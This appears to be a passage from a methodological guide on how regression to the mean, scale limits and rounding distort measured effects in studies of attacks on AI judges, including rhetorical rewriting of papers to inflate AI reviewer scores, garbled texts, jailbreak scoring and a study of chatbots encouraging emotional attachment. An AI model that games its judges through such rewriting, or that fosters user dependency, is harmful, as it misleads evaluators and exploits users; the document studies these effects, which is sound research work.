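Oldham's method fails badly when the researcher has selected items by their baseline score. In *Intervention differential effects and regression to the mean*, Beggs, Briscoe and colleagues (2020) simulated the body-mass index of 5,000 men and enrolled only those with an index of at least 30 in a simulated weight-loss programme. When they made the programme equally effective for everyone, the method still showed an effect that depended on starting weight in every simulated study. When they made it more effective for heavier men, with a true correlation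 of −0.39, the method gave +0.13, which has the wrong sign. Adding a control group reduced the rate of false alarms to between 5% and 7%.

In the running example, the texts that first scored below 5 have a standard deviation of 0.74 in their first scores, because the cut-off limits the range. The cut-off doesn't limit their second scores, so the standard deviation rises to 1.19, an increase of more than half without any attack.

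A researcher could also keep the simple plot and compare its slope with the −0.3 that noise would produce, instead of with zero. But the researcher would need to know how large the noise is, and Fontanari and Santos stress that this cannot be estimated from one score before the change and one score after.

### When a change makes quality harder to read

So far the perturbation has not affected how well the scorer works. Now suppose it garbles the text, so the scorer has more trouble telling good work from bad. If the correlation with the original scores drops to 0.5 while the mean and spread stay the same, a text that scored 3 now has an expected score of 4.5, and a text that scored 9 has an expected score of 7.5.

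The weak text gains 1.5 points, of which a neutral rewrite would have brought 0.9. The garbling caused the other 0.6, which is a real rise in the expected score that the text doesn't deserve. A student with a weak essay could benefit from this. If the pass mark is 6 on the rounded score, a text first scored 3 has a 7% chance of passing after a neutral rewrite and a 22% chance after the garbling.

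Lower scores for strong texts offset the gains among weak ones, so the mean score shift over the whole batch is zero. The chance that a text first scored 9 will fail rises from under 1% to 6%. An attack that really inflated scores would also raise the scores of strong texts, at least until they reached the top of the scale.

A neutral-rewrite control does not remove this effect, because the neutral rewrite leaves the text readable. Among texts scoring below 5, the garbled versions would gain 0.95 points and the neutral rewrites 0.57, so the garbling would look like an attack that raises scores by 0.38 points. Among texts scoring above 7, the same garbling would lower scores by 0.38 points. A study needs texts from both ends of the scale to detect this pattern.

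Garbling can lower the correlation without moving expected scores further towards the middle. If it only made the second scores noisier, they would spread out more, but the weak text's expected score would stay at 3.9. Expected scores move closer together only if the scorer responds less to real differences between texts. In the example, it reflects only 0.5/0.7 = 71% of those differences.

A scorer might plausibly do this because a score near the average is a safe guess when it can't tell how good a text is. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found a similar pattern. When AI markers were given example essays, their scores bunched together and moved towards the human average, but they ranked the essays they were marking no better than before. The human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either (an average correlation of 0.054),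 so there was very little agreed ranking for the models to match. The study changed the instructions and not the essays, so it shows that scores can bunch together without better judgement, but not that garbling causes it.

Other evidence goes against the safe-guess idea. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), ChatGPT rated academic articles 30 times each from the full text, a shortened text, or the title and abstract alone, and the ratings were averaged. No article scored below 2.89 with full or shortened texts, but the lowest score was 2.13 with only the title and abstract. Some scores therefore moved *away* from the middle when the model had far less information, perhaps because it penalised articles for leaving out what the full text contained.

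A change that looks destructive may remove little information that the scorer uses. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested a scoring system based on a language model and found that spelling errors had no noticeable effect until they altered more than 30% of the characters. That system scored content, not writing skill, so fewer errors might be enough to affect an essay grader. To attribute a rise in low scores to lost information, a researcher should therefore show that high scores fell more than they do after a neutral rewrite.

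### A test case from model updates

The same pattern appears when the input stays the same but the model changes. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of small language models: Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. These models answered questions instead of scoring texts, but the same statistics apply when each question is treated as a text and its score is the share of ten attempts that the model gets right.

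Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but accuracy on many individual questions changed much more. Cacioli counted a change as reliable if it exceeded a threshold based on the measured noise, which in practice meant gaining or losing at least two correct answers out of ten.

Whether accuracy rose or fell depended strongly on where it started. Of the 454 Llama questions in the analysis that started at 0% to 20% accuracy, 163 improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that started at 80% to 100%, 105 got worse and none improved. With Qwen, 83% of the questions that started low improved, and 81% of those that started high changed, mostly for the worse. Cacioli calls this "consistent with regression toward the middle of the accuracy range".

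**Sampling noise** explains little of the rise in the lowest scores or the fall in the highest. Cacioli split each question's ten attempts into random halves and estimated reliabilities of 0.966 to 0.996 for the four models. Llama 3 had a reliability of 0.973 and an average accuracy of 37%. Regression to the mean should therefore raise its accuracy on a question it always got wrong by only (1 − 0.973) × 37 ≈ 1 percentage point on a repeat. An improvement had to be at least 20 points to count as reliable.

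Noise affects scores more on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. Most of the questions were always right or always wrong for a given model, and these raise the overall reliability without showing how reliable the other scores are. If a question has a true accuracy of 50% under both versions, the two sets of ten attempts will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. Each of those differences would count as a reliable change by Cacioli's threshold.

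Cacioli also compared the results with 1,000 random shuffles of the version labels, but this check seems to have answered a different question. For Qwen, 560 questions changed, and the shuffles produced more than 299 improvements only 5% of the time. That is also what one would get by tossing a coin for the direction of each of the 560 changes. The comparison therefore tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, and not whether there were more changes than noise would cause. (For Llama, the paper gives conflicting totals of 426 and 591 changed questions, so the Qwen figures are safer.)

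Cacioli dropped every question that was at exactly 0% or 100% under both versions, since no change was detectable there. This removed 1,048 questions for Llama and 1,348 for Qwen. As a result, questions that started at 0% or 100% stayed in the analysis only if they moved. The published counts imply that these made up 382 of the 952 remaining Llama questions and 368 of the 652 remaining Qwen questions.

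Putting the dropped questions back makes the pattern much weaker. Cacioli does not say how many of them were always wrong and how many always right, but the other counts narrow it down to these ranges:

| Starting accuracy | Changed, as reported | Changed, with dropped questions restored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 0% to 20% | 36% | 14% to 17% |
| Llama, 80% to 100% | 56% | 15% to 20% |
| Qwen, 0% to 20% | 83% | 21% to 24% |
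| Qwen, 80% to 100% | 81% | 20% to 23% |

Cacioli reports the overall rates of change before and after the exclusion, and states that the high rates apply only to the questions that remained. But the breakdown by starting accuracy covers only those questions.

**The limits of the scale.** Restoring the questions changes how many moved but not the direction, which the limits of the scale largely determine. A question with no correct answers, or just one, cannot lose two. It was therefore almost impossible for a question that started low to count as deteriorated, or for one that started high to count as improved. The same problem arises in medicine, where *Recovery after stroke* argues that on a scale with a ceiling, the correlation between patients' initial impairment and their recovery can be spurious even without measurement noise.

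**Real change in individual questions.** The limits of the scale determine the direction of a change but don't cause it. Repeats of the same model agreed so closely that accuracy on individual questions must really have changed. For Qwen, the average change was 67 percentage points on the 652 questions in the analysis and zero on the others. This implies that the question-by-question correlation between the two versions' accuracies was at most about 0.71, although each version's reliability was close to 0.99.

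As in Galton's case, the two things measured are really different, and the extremes move towards the middle even though each measurement is precise. Near-perfect agreement between exact repeats therefore doesn't protect an attack study against regression to the mean.

A "real" change here is one that would show up again if the same models answered the same questions. It doesn't necessarily mean that the newer model knows more about the subject. Cacioli asked each question in only one wording, so the result on a question may have changed because the new version happened to handle that wording better or worse. This corresponds to wording noise in a scorer.

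Cacioli's best evidence for something more systematic is the breakdown by subject. Llama got worse at physics but better at law, psychology and economics, while Qwen got worse at law but better at the other three. If the two versions of a model were equally good at a subject, improvements and deteriorations in that subject should roughly balance, so these imbalances point to real differences between versions. But the differences are small, at 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen on a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. They don't explain most of the changes, which went in both directions within the same subject.

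A larger follow-up confirms that scores on individual questions really change in both directions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions and tasks, with 50 attempts at each. On all three benchmarks and in all three pairings of models, some items reliably improved while others reliably got worse. Between 12% and 24% of items changed by at least 20 percentage points. When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels, no items appeared to change in at least 95% of the shuffles.

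Xu and Wu also grouped one benchmark's questions by the benchmark's own difficulty labels. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose by 8.4 points on the easy questions, 2.7 on the medium ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. If they had sorted the questions by GPT-5.4's own results, regression to the mean would have made the hardest group gain most. The labels are a crude guide to difficulty, since GPT-5.4 did slightly better on the medium questions than on the easy ones, and these are different models from Cacioli's. But a label that exists before the first scoring cannot contain that scoring's noise. To test whether weak texts are more vulnerable, an attack study can likewise sort them by a human grade or by another scorer's marks.

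## What do the top and bottom of the scale do to a measured effect?

The limits of the scale push scores inwards, as regression to the mean does. Regression to the mean cancels out over a whole batch, but the effect of the limits doesn't if most of the texts score near the same end. The workshop notes *Systematic Measurement Error on Bounded Scales* point out that psychologists use the term "floor and ceiling effects" and economists use "censored data".

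### Noise at the edge of the scale

Take a text with a lasting score of exactly 1, the lowest score the rubric allows. When the noise is positive, the recorded score rises with it. When the noise is negative, the scale cuts the score off at 1. Nothing balances the upward errors, so the average recorded score is above 1. If the noise follows a bell curve, the excess is its standard deviation times the height of the curve at the centre:

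1 + 0.822 × 0.399 = 1.33.

Now suppose a perturbation makes the scorer less consistent, doubling the standard deviation of the noise, and does nothing else. The excess doubles too, from 0.328 to 0.656, and the average becomes 1.66. The score shift is +0.33, although the lasting score is the same as before. At the top of the scale, the same perturbation lowers scores:

| Lasting score | Average with noise of 0.82 | Average with noise of 1.64 | Score shift |
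|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.66 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.27 | +0.23 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.09 | +0.09 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 8.96 | 8.73 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 9.67 | 9.34 | −0.33 |

The exact numbers depend on the bell curve, but the direction of the effect does not. A text can average exactly 1 only if the scorer gives it a 1 every time, so any inconsistency raises the average. Repeating the scoring does not fix this, because the text in the top row would still average 1.33 over a thousand scorings. A neutral rewrite removes the effect only if it makes the scorer as inconsistent as the attack does.

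This matters little for the batch in the running example, because fewer than one text in a thousand has a lasting score below 2. It matters a great deal in jailbreak research, where a refusal gets a StrongREJECT score of 0, so scoring errors can only raise the average of a batch of refused requests. If the scorer mistakes 4% of refusals for answers and gives those an average score of 0.5, the batch averages 0.02. If an attack makes the refusals harder to read and the scorer misreads 10% of them, the average rises to 0.05, even though the model still refused every request.

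### Rounding, and scorers that use few values

Rounding barely changes the averages in the running example. A text with a lasting score of 6.3 sometimes gets a 6 and sometimes a 7, but its average is still 6.3 because the noise is nearly as wide as one step of the scale.

Rounding matters more when a scorer is very consistent. Without noise, an attack that adds 0.2 points moves a text from 6.4 to 6.6, which the scorer records as a rise from 6 to 7. A text that goes from 6.0 to 6.2 stays at 6. If the texts are spread evenly between whole numbers, one in five gains a full point and the rest gain nothing. The mean shift of 0.2 is correct, but the attack appears to work well on a vulnerable minority when it raised every unrounded score equally.

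Rounding can also make two changes appear to reinforce each other. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden score of 2.2 and two changes that each add 0.2. Either change alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. Researchers who tested two attack edits separately and then together could conclude from such scores that the edits work only as a pair.

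Rahul and colleagues tested whether language models treat people with two particular identities differently from what the separate effects of those identities would predict. They built 150 artificial data sets in which the effects of the identities added up, then rounded the answers to the questionnaire's scale. Their test should have given a false positive in 5% of the data sets, but did so in 40%. Even after they left out the combinations in which rounding alone creates a detectable effect, the figure was 20%.

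In a further set of simulations, the rate of false alarms ranged from 18% to 100%. When Rahul and colleagues kept the rounded, cut-off noise but adjusted the average answers so that the effects added up exactly on the answer scale, the rate dropped to 4.7%. This shows that the test works on rounded, cut-off data, and that the false alarms arose because rounding and the scale limits had changed the averages.

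The same problem is larger when a scorer uses only a few of the available values. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that language-model judges bunch their scores near the top and often give ties. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* provides a clear example. It tested whether judges mark a text lower if the request includes an earlier, failing score, which the researchers invented at random. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a 93% probability to a score beginning with 5 when it saw no earlier score, and almost 100% to a score beginning with 4 when it saw one. Whether the invented score was 1.0 or 3.9 made practically no difference.

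A jump like this shows that the push was strong enough to move the judge to the next value it uses, but not how strong the push was. The researchers picked this text because the effect on it was large, so it isn't typical.

One remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If the 5 and the 4 are whole-number scores, the judge's rating without an earlier score is 0.926 × 5 + 0.074 × 4 = 4.93. This weighted score can show a small effect before the judge's most probable score changes, but it still can't go above 5.

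### How limits create differences between groups

Suppose an attack adds 2 points to the underlying score of every paper. Weak papers go from 4 to 6. Strong papers go from 9 to 11, which the scorer records as 10, the top of the scale. The strong papers seem half as vulnerable, although the attack had the same underlying effect on both groups. Adding noise doesn't change this (the strong papers' recorded average goes from 8.96 to 9.96). Subtracting the shift from a neutral rewrite doesn't either, because that shift is close to zero in both groups.

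An author whose paper already has a 9 can gain only one recorded point, and the recorded score is what counts for that author. A claim that the attack gains less for strong papers is therefore correct if it is about recorded scores. It would be an error to conclude that the scorer is more resistant to the attack on strong papers.

Comparisons between scorers have the same weakness. A lenient scorer that gives most texts a 9 will seem more robust than a harsh one that gives them a 4. Large differences in harshness do occur, as in Sunkavalli's essay audit.

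Many researchers handle comparisons between groups with a method called difference-in-differences, which economists use to study changes in policy. It takes the change in the treated group and subtracts the change in a comparison group:

effect = (attacked after − attacked before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the attack both groups would have changed by the same amount. The limits of the scale can break this assumption. Suppose a researcher attacks weak texts, which average 4, and uses strong texts, which average 9, as the comparison. Between the two scorings, a model update adds 2 points to every underlying score, and the attack has no effect. The recorded average rises from 4 to 6 for the weak texts but only from 9 to 10, the top of the scale, for the strong ones, so the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = +1 point. If the researcher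 had attacked the strong texts instead, the estimate would have been −1.

Randomly choosing which texts to attack prevents this. Both groups then start with roughly the same mix of scores, so the limits distort them in the same way, and an attack with no effect gets an estimate near zero. A real effect still comes out too small if many texts reach the top of the scale.

The assumption of parallel trends is fragile even when no text is near a limit. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that trends that are parallel in points are usually not parallel as ratios. Suppose the share of comparison texts that pass goes from 40% to 60%, and the share of attacked texts from 20% to 40%. Both shares rise by 20 percentage points, so on that measure the attack has no effect. As a ratio, the comparison share grew by half. The same growth would take the attacked share from 20% to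 only 30%, so the other 10 points would be attributed to the attack. The data cannot show which measure is right, so a researcher has to argue for one from knowledge of how the scorer works.

### Dividing by the room left to rise

In this example, correcting for the ceiling by dividing each gain by the largest possible gain replaces one error with a larger one in the opposite direction. The weak papers gained 2 of a possible 6 points, or 33%, and the strong papers gained 1 of a possible 1, or 100%. The true effects are equal, but the strong papers now seem three times as vulnerable as the weak ones, where before they seemed half as vulnerable. The correction would be right only if an attack closed the same fraction of the gap to 10 for every text, and there is no general reason to expect that.

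Applied text by text, the ratio also turns pure noise into an effect. Suppose a text is equally likely to score 8 or 9 each time, with no attack. There are four equally likely pairs of scores:

- 8 then 8, or 9 then 9: a ratio of 0
- 8 then 9: a gain of 1 out of 2, or +0.5
- 9 then 8: a loss of 1 with a possible gain of 1, or −1

The average is (0 + 0 + 0.5 − 1)/4 = −0.125, so the text's score seems to have fallen. If the text is equally likely to score 9 or 10, the ratio is undefined when it starts at 10, because there is no room left to divide by. Dropping those cases leaves 9 then 9 (a ratio of 0) and 9 then 10 (a ratio of +1), which average +0.5. Dividing a group's average gain by its average room avoids these problems with single texts, but not the overcorrection.

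*Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) shows how much the choice of scale can matter in real results. Accuracy rose from 17% to 62% on the easy part of a benchmark, but only from 57% to 66% on real data. The paper estimated that 78.5% of the benchmark gain failed to carry over when gains were measured in percentage points, 60.0% when each gain was divided by the initial error rate, and 80.3% when gains were measured in log-odds (the logarithm of correct answers divided by wrong ones). The benchmark gain was larger on all three scales, so that conclusion is safe, but the size of the shortfall depends on the scale.

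### Two checks on real data

The anchoring study is a good candidate for a ceiling effect. Its 20 texts were meant to be competent but not exceptional, which on its scale of 0 to 5 typically means scores from 3 to 5. Because scores that high have little room to rise, anything that made the judges less consistent would lower the average. The invented earlier score lowered ratings by an average of 0.247 points across the eight judges.

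To test this, the researchers looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average baseline score of at least 3.0 but below 4.5. Fifty of them showed a drop, and the mean change was −0.227 (95% interval −0.343 to −0.098), nearly as large as the overall effect. For a text with an underlying score of 4, noise alone could cause such a drop only if the noise's standard deviation rose from almost nothing to about 1.5 points. GPT-4.1's drop was larger, at 0.411, but the published effect size implies that its scores had a total spread of only about 0.6 points, including the differences between texts. The ceiling can therefore explain at most a small part of the result.

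A second check, using regression, is less convincing than the 60 combinations away from the ceiling. Without adjustment, the drop was 0.211 points smaller for each point of distance between the baseline and the ceiling, which is what a ceiling effect predicts. Adjusting for the judge and the type of task did not reduce the slope, which was now 0.297, but made it less certain, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.647. The researchers put more weight on another version, which ignored the direction of the effect and found a slope near zero.

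In the other case, a limit of the scale did change the results. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played a user who grew more attached over as many as 12 turns, and control conversations left out the escalation. Two judges scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) through 1 (neutral) to 3 (actively encourages attachment). The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 52.4% of replies a 0. The second judge, GPT-5.2, gave only 8.9% a 0 and gave 61.4% a 1.

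The second judge therefore had a floor of about 1 in practice, although the rubric allowed scores of 0. Its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the main judge. This left less room for the controls to score below the escalated conversations, and the effects shrank. Of 24 planned comparisons, 22 showed a statistically significant rise with the main judge but only 12 with the second. In seven, the two judges' scores gave effects with opposite signs. Yet their overall scores for the 800 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.80, high enough that many researchers would treat the judges as interchangeable.

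A raised floor can shrink an effect or even reverse it. Suppose four control replies deserve scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2, and four replies under pressure deserve 1 each. The true average rises from 0.5 to 1. A judge that scores every 0 as a 1 gives the controls 1, 1, 1 and 2, so its average falls from 1.25 to 1. The raised floor hides the rises from 0 to 1 but not the fall from 2 to 1. This reversal is possible only because some replies deserve lower scores under pressure. If every true score had risen or stayed the same, a raised floor could have hidden the effect but not reversed it.

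Singh and colleagues suspect that the difference came from a rubric clause that told judges to give ordinary sympathy for a distressed user a 1 rather than a 0. The clause was meant for only some of the criteria, but the second judge may have applied it to all of them. The floor probably does not account for all seven reversals, because the judges also disagreed about individual conversations. Their rank correlation within a single chatbot's conversations averaged only 0.47. The two judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98), and Singh and colleagues treat that ranking, not the size of the effects, as their reliable finding.

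They also say that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not encourage dependency more under pressure because its control score of 0.501, the highest of the eight, left little headroom. The scale goes up to 3, so its upper limit cannot explain this result.

### Models of an underlying score

A censored model, often called a Tobit model, can estimate how far scores would have moved if the scale had no limits. It treats a recorded 10 as "10 or more". It assumes that the underlying scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every condition, and that the attack moves the whole curve. The model uses the height of the curve for each score inside the scale, and the area under the curve beyond the limit for each score at the limit. It then finds the movement that makes the recorded scores most probable.

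If the underlying scores of strong papers are normally distributed with a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the scale stops at 10, about 25% of the papers get the maximum. An attack that adds 2 points to the underlying scores raises that share to about 75%, but it raises the recorded average by only 1 point, from 8.77 to 9.77. The full effect can still be calculated from the two shares. The maximum was 0.67 standard deviations above the mean before the attack and is 0.67 below it afterwards, so the mean has moved by 1.33 standard deviations, or 1.33 × 1.5 = 2 points.

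*The As-If Machine* (2026) used a censored model to study whether personalised AI scenarios change people's attitudes to policy risks. In one of its two experiments, the share of people choosing the highest answer rose by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the model gave larger effects than ordinary averages did.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed spread. In the example, 75% of papers at the maximum implies a gain of 2 points if the standard deviation is still 1.5, 1.5 points if the attack halved it, and 3 points if the attack doubled it. The papers below the maximum contain some information about the spread, but they are only a quarter of the total. If an attack only doubles the noise near the floor, a model with a fixed spread will show part of the extra noise as a rise.

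A censored model also makes no sense if no true scores lie beyond the limit. For example, a firmer refusal does not have a hidden StrongREJECT score of −1.

Ordered-response models do not assume that the steps of the scale are equal. They place cut points along the underlying scale, nine for a rubric from 1 to 10, and estimate where each one lies. The recorded score depends on which cut points the underlying score exceeds. This suits scorers that use few values, because a rarely used score gets a narrow interval. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* likewise assumes an underlying score behind both human and language-model ratings.

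Rahul and colleagues found that 10 of their 13 language models attributed less anxiety to people described as both transgender and queer than the two labels separately would predict. A ceiling effect would produce this shortfall, but the result had the same direction when they used ordered-response models to check for one, so a ceiling does not explain it. Rewording the prompts had a larger effect, leaving the shortfall in only a few language models.

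These models still assume that the attack moves the underlying score by the same amount at every cut point, and that the cut points stay where they are. A harsh scorer and a lenient one have different cut points, and so may two versions of the same scoring model. According to *Changes-in-Changes for Ordered Choice Models with Underreporting* (2024), combining the approach with difference-in-differences also requires the researcher to restrict how both the average and the spread of the underlying scores differ across groups and over time. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend logit models for outcomes with a limited set of values. The simplest logit model assumes parallel trends in log-odds, which is a different assumption from parallel trends in points but no weaker.

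A study can also report the change at each step of the scale without assuming anything about underlying scores. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) points out that splitting a scale at one threshold captures only one of the possible effects. A rubric from 1 to 10 has nine, which are the changes in the share of texts scoring at least 2, at least 3, and so on up to 10. The AI-reviewer study's share of papers rated 6 or higher uses one of these thresholds. On a whole-number scale, the nine changes add up exactly to the shift in the mean score, so reporting them all shows where on the scale the shift came from. If the share of texts scoring 10 rises sharply, the mean may understate how far the attack moved those texts.

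## How much of the gain from rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer is real?

The data from the AI-reviewer study by Li and colleagues show regression to the mean, a practical ceiling and a real effect of rhetoric. The published tables are detailed enough to roughly estimate the size of each.

Its 120 papers came from ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six ranges of average human rating. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper in full. In the main experiment they changed one feature at a time, in a favourable or an unfavourable direction:

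- **Novelty:** more assertive or more cautious claims
- **Scope:** broader or narrower framing of where the results apply
- **Evidence:** more or less emphasis on the reported comparisons
- **Contributions:** signposted, or woven into the narrative
- **Technical language:** more formal or plainer
- **Vocabulary and syntax:** more sophisticated or simpler

This produced 2,880 rewrites. In a second experiment, called joint rewriting, the models made all six favourable changes at once. The five AI reviewers rated every version under a standard prompt and a strict one. Under the strict prompt, they had to base high ratings on concrete evidence and reward presentation only if it changed the scientific assessment. They produced 42,396 reviews in total, including those from some experiments with repeated rewriting.

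Li and colleagues chose the papers by their human ratings and also kept rewrites that lowered scores, so regression to the mean does not affect the average over all 120 papers. But each reviewer scored most manuscripts only once under each prompt, and only an auxiliary audit included repeat reviews. The researchers therefore subtract a single noisy original score from the scores of all of a paper's rewrites.

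### The same papers grouped in two ways

Joint rewriting raised ratings by 0.20 points on average. The table breaks this down by the AI reviewer's score for the original, and then by the human rating. A "comparison" is one original and one rewrite, rated by the same reviewer under the same prompt.

| Original rating | Shift by AI score, as published | Shift by AI score, weighted | Comparisons (approx.) | Shift by human rating | Papers |
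|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.42 | +0.98 | 420 | +0.28 | 40 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.51 | +0.11 | 720 | +0.23 | 40 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.19 | +0.27 | 750 | +0.10 | 37 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.88 | −0.38 | 510 | +0.20 | 3 |

The published averages give every combination of reviewer and prompt the same weight, however few papers it contains. Under the standard prompt, Qwen 3.5 Flash rated only two originals at 3 or below. Those two papers gained an average of 6 points when Opus rewrote them, and that average counts as much as the one for the 54 papers that GPT-5 mini rated that low under the strict prompt. The weighted column instead weights each combination by its number of papers, as implied by the other tables. With this correction, the rise for the lowest-rated papers shrinks by about a third and the fall for the highest-rated papers by more than half, but both remain.

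In the weighted figures, papers that started at 6 or 7 gained more than those that started at 4 or 5, which regression to the mean doesn't predict. The likely reason is the rating scale. The average original score in each band implies that the reviewers gave almost only 3, 5, 6 and 8. A paper rated 5 gains one point if it moves up a step and loses two if it moves down, while a paper rated 6 gains two or loses one. If a fifth of the papers at each rating moved up a step by chance and a fifth moved down, the 5s would lose 0.2 points on average and the 6s would gain 0.2.

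Grouping by human rating removes most of the pattern because the human ratings don't share the random error in the AI's first review. Papers that an AI reviewer rated 3 include a disproportionate number that it happened to underrate, whereas among papers that humans rated low, the AI's underratings and overratings tend to cancel out.

The human bands only loosely separate the papers that the AI consistently scores high from those it doesn't, because human and AI ratings of the originals had rank correlations of only 0.40 to 0.62. If rewriting really did help more with the papers that the AI consistently scores lowest, grouping by human rating would understate the difference. The decline from +0.28 to +0.10 over the first three bands could reflect such a difference. The top human band has only three papers, too few to support either conclusion.

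### Unfavourable rewrites also raised low scores

Unfavourable rewriting raised scores in the lowest AI band, though it should have lowered them if rhetoric caused the rise there. Under the standard prompt, papers first rated 3 or below gained 0.69 to 0.93 points after an unfavourable rewrite, depending on the feature, and 0.65 to 1.05 after a favourable one. For example, more cautious claims of novelty raised their scores by 0.69 and more assertive claims by 0.65. Only 20 papers were in this band, but under the strict prompt there were 73, and they still gained 0.59 to 0.94 points from unfavourable rewrites. Papers first rated 8 lost points even after favourable rewrites.

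The pattern is easiest to see with a single reviewer. These are the average shifts over all six features when GPT-5.5 was both rewriter and reviewer, under the standard prompt:

| Original rating | Papers | After favourable rewrites | After unfavourable rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | +0.71 | +0.58 |
| 5 | 48 | +0.20 | +0.11 |
| 6 | 55 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 5 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

A straight line fitted to each column, weighted by the number of papers, has a slope of −0.29 for the favourable rewrites and −0.27 for the unfavourable ones. Noise alone could produce most of that slope. The original ratings in this table have a variance of 1.09. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured repeat noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for GPT-5.5. Noise of that size would contribute 0.25 to the variance, or 23%, and give a slope of −0.23, before counting any wording noise. Their papers and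 instructions were different, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little of the slope to be explained by weak papers being especially vulnerable.

The limits of the scale also contribute to this, because scores at either end could move in only one direction, as with Cacioli's multiple-choice questions. For papers first rated 8, the average change and the average *absolute* change are the same size in practically every condition, which means that no paper's average went up. The rubric allowed a 10, but 8 was the ceiling in practice. Similarly, almost no paper first rated 3 fell lower.

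The lowest band rose after every kind of rewrite, but this agreement is much weaker evidence than 24 independent results would be. For each reviewer and prompt, Li and colleagues compared all 24 single-feature rewrites of a paper with the same original score. If that score was low by chance, all 24 shifts are too high.

There is a further sign that the shifts of individual papers are mostly noise. Li and colleagues averaged each paper's shift over the twelve kinds of single-feature rewrite and compared the two prompts. The ratings themselves had a rank correlation of 0.86 across prompts, but the shifts had one of only 0.08. If some papers were especially easy to inflate, one would expect roughly the same papers to gain under both prompts. (The prompts might make a reviewer respond to different things, but then the vulnerability belongs to the combination of paper and prompt, and not to the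 paper.)

Li and colleagues describe the pattern across score bands as descriptive and say that it may partly reflect regression to the mean and the limits of the scale.

### Comparing a paper's two opposite versions

Let O be the score of the original, F the score of the favourable version and U the score of the unfavourable one. The difference between the two score shifts is

(F − O) − (U − O) = F − U.

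The original score cancels out, along with its random error. So does anything else that changes both versions' scores equally, such as a tendency to score text higher when a language model has polished it.

For evidence framing, the difference is +0.289 − (−0.303) = 0.59 points. It is 0.54 for novelty, 0.43 for scope and only 0.01 for vocabulary and syntax. Li and colleagues also averaged each paper's difference over both rewriters, both prompts and all five reviewers. The version with more emphasis on evidence scored higher for 116 of the 120 papers and lower for three. For vocabulary and syntax, the more sophisticated version scored higher for 62 papers and lower for 51, which is about what we would expect if there were no effect. Neither noise nor a few unusual papers can therefore explain the result on evidence.

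Grouping this difference by the AI's original score gives a very different picture from grouping the shifts. These are the results for evidence framing under the strict prompt, which has more papers in the lowest band:

| Original AI rating | Papers | Favourable | Unfavourable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 73 | +1.34 | +0.59 | 0.75 |
| 4 to 5 | 104 | +0.11 | −0.53 | 0.64 |
| 6 to 7 | 86 | +0.46 | −0.56 | 1.02 |
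| 8 to 10 | 49 | −0.31 | −1.45 | 1.13 |

(The same paper can be in several bands, because the reviewers rated it differently.)

The direction of the emphasis mattered in every band, and if anything it mattered more for papers that started high, even though in the favourable column alone emphasising the evidence appears to help weak papers most and hurt strong ones. Under the standard prompt the differences are smaller but follow the same pattern, at 0.28 and 0.38 in the two lower bands and 0.53 and 0.48 in the two upper ones. The scale's uneven steps distort the comparison between bands, so the exact order means little.

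The size of the difference also depends on which model does the rewriting. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.8's two versions were 0.63 points apart on evidence, and GPT-5.5's were 0.30 apart. Joint rewriting produced an average gain of 0.38 for Opus and 0.03 for GPT-5.5. A single figure for how far rhetoric can move an AI reviewer would therefore be misleading.

The practical ceiling can also hide real gains. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave 104 of the 120 originals an 8, and Opus's joint rewrites raised its average score by only 0.23. Under the strict prompt, its average for the originals was 1.26 points lower, and the same rewrites raised the average by 0.70. The strict prompt may have changed more than how far scores could rise, but a reader who saw only the standard results could easily mistake Gemini's high scores for robustness.

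### Gain over what?

The 0.59 points are the difference between two rewrites, so they don't show how much an author would gain from one of them. If a neutral rewrite had no effect, emphasising the evidence would gain about 0.29 points and playing it down would lose about 0.30. But the same difference could arise if a neutral rewrite gained 0.29 points, emphasising the evidence added nothing more, and only playing it down lowered the score.

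Under the standard prompt, Sonnet 5's ratings fell by an average of 0.22 points across the twelve kinds of rewrite. They fell by an average of 0.06 when Opus made the claims of novelty more assertive, and by 0.50 when it made them more cautious. The assertive versions therefore scored lower on average than the originals, but they might have scored higher than neutral rewrites, which might also have lost points.

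The midpoint between the two versions can stand in for a neutral rewrite only if the favourable and unfavourable instructions shift the score by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the design doesn't ensure this. Under that assumption, nearly all of the +0.289 for evidence framing would be a real gain, because the midpoint is −0.01.

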